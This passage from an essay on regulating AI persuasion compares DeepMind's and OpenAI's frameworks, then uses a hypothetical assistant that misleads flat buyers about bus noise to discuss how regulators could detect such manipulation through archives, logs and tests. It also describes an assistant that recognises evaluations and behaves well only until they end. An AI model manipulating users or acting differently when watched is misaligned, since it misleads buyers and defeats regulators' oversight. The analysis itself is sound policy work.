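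Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse the model to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in a way likely to cause severe harm. The company based the threshold on its research into how generative AI manipulates people, and has since built evaluations for it. It judged that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold.

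OpenAI moved in the other direction, removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of four risk categories in the first version, in 2023, and the company had rated GPT-4o a medium persuasion risk, just above low. The revised framework covers risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They must also be plausible, measurable, largely new, and either sudden or irreversible. Persuasion tends to work gradually and has a long history, so it fits these criteria poorly. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations.

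OpenAI's approach covers ordinary misuse, so the company can close a campaign's account even if the model doesn't threaten a catastrophe. But a usage rule takes effect only when somebody breaks it. It doesn't commit OpenAI to measuring how persuasive a model is before release, or to holding the model back if the results are alarming. DeepMind's threshold gives DeepMind a reason to do both. However, the words "substantially" and "severe" in its definition leave the company a lot of discretion, and experiments on supplements or investment funds provide little evidence about manipulation on that scale.

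Neither framework would apply to the case of the flat, because an assistant that misled every buyer on the website about noise would still fall far short of what either company counts as severe harm.

### How a regulator would find out

A misleading personalised description is harder to report to a regulator than a misleading newspaper advertisement, which any reader can cut out and send in. Only Maya sees the description written for her, and she won't complain about a bus she doesn't know about. If she finds out about it after moving in, she may have no copy of what the assistant told her. Daniel's copy wouldn't help her much, because his description was different.

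EU law has partly solved this for advertising. Very large online platforms must keep a public archive of their advertisements, with the main criteria used to target them, and approved researchers can request other data. The political advertising regulation also provides for a public archive. But a chatbot's answer may not count as an advertisement. An archive that stores one copy of each advertisement also doesn't suit a system that writes a new description for every reader. Publishing the conversations instead would expose what people told the chatbot in private.

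A regulator could require operators to keep each description for a limited time, along with the facts the model received, the version of its instructions and the profile entries it used. The records would leave out the buyer's name. An auditor could then look up the flat and count how often its descriptions mention the bus to buyers who wanted quiet. Data protection law would still limit how long the operator could keep these records, since a detailed profile can identify a person without a name.

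Regulators can also run their own tests. Before the Dutch election in October 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority gave several chatbots the views of invented voters and asked which party suited each voter. The chatbots ranked one of the same two parties first in more than half of cases. The authority warned people not to rely on chatbots for voting advice. The tests didn't require access to the companies' logs, but they couldn't establish why the chatbots favoured those parties.

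Zac and Gal found that a neutral language model could detect manipulative wording in shopping conversations with moderate accuracy, which might help a regulator choose which conversations to read. An operator could try to defeat such tests by having the assistant recognise them and behave well until they finish. The Commission's guidelines give a system that learns to suspend bad behaviour during an evaluation as an example of deception, which Article 5 may prohibit if significant harm is likely. The harm in the case of the flat is probably too small for Article 5, but comparing the answers given to test accounts with the logs of real buyers would still reveal the difference.
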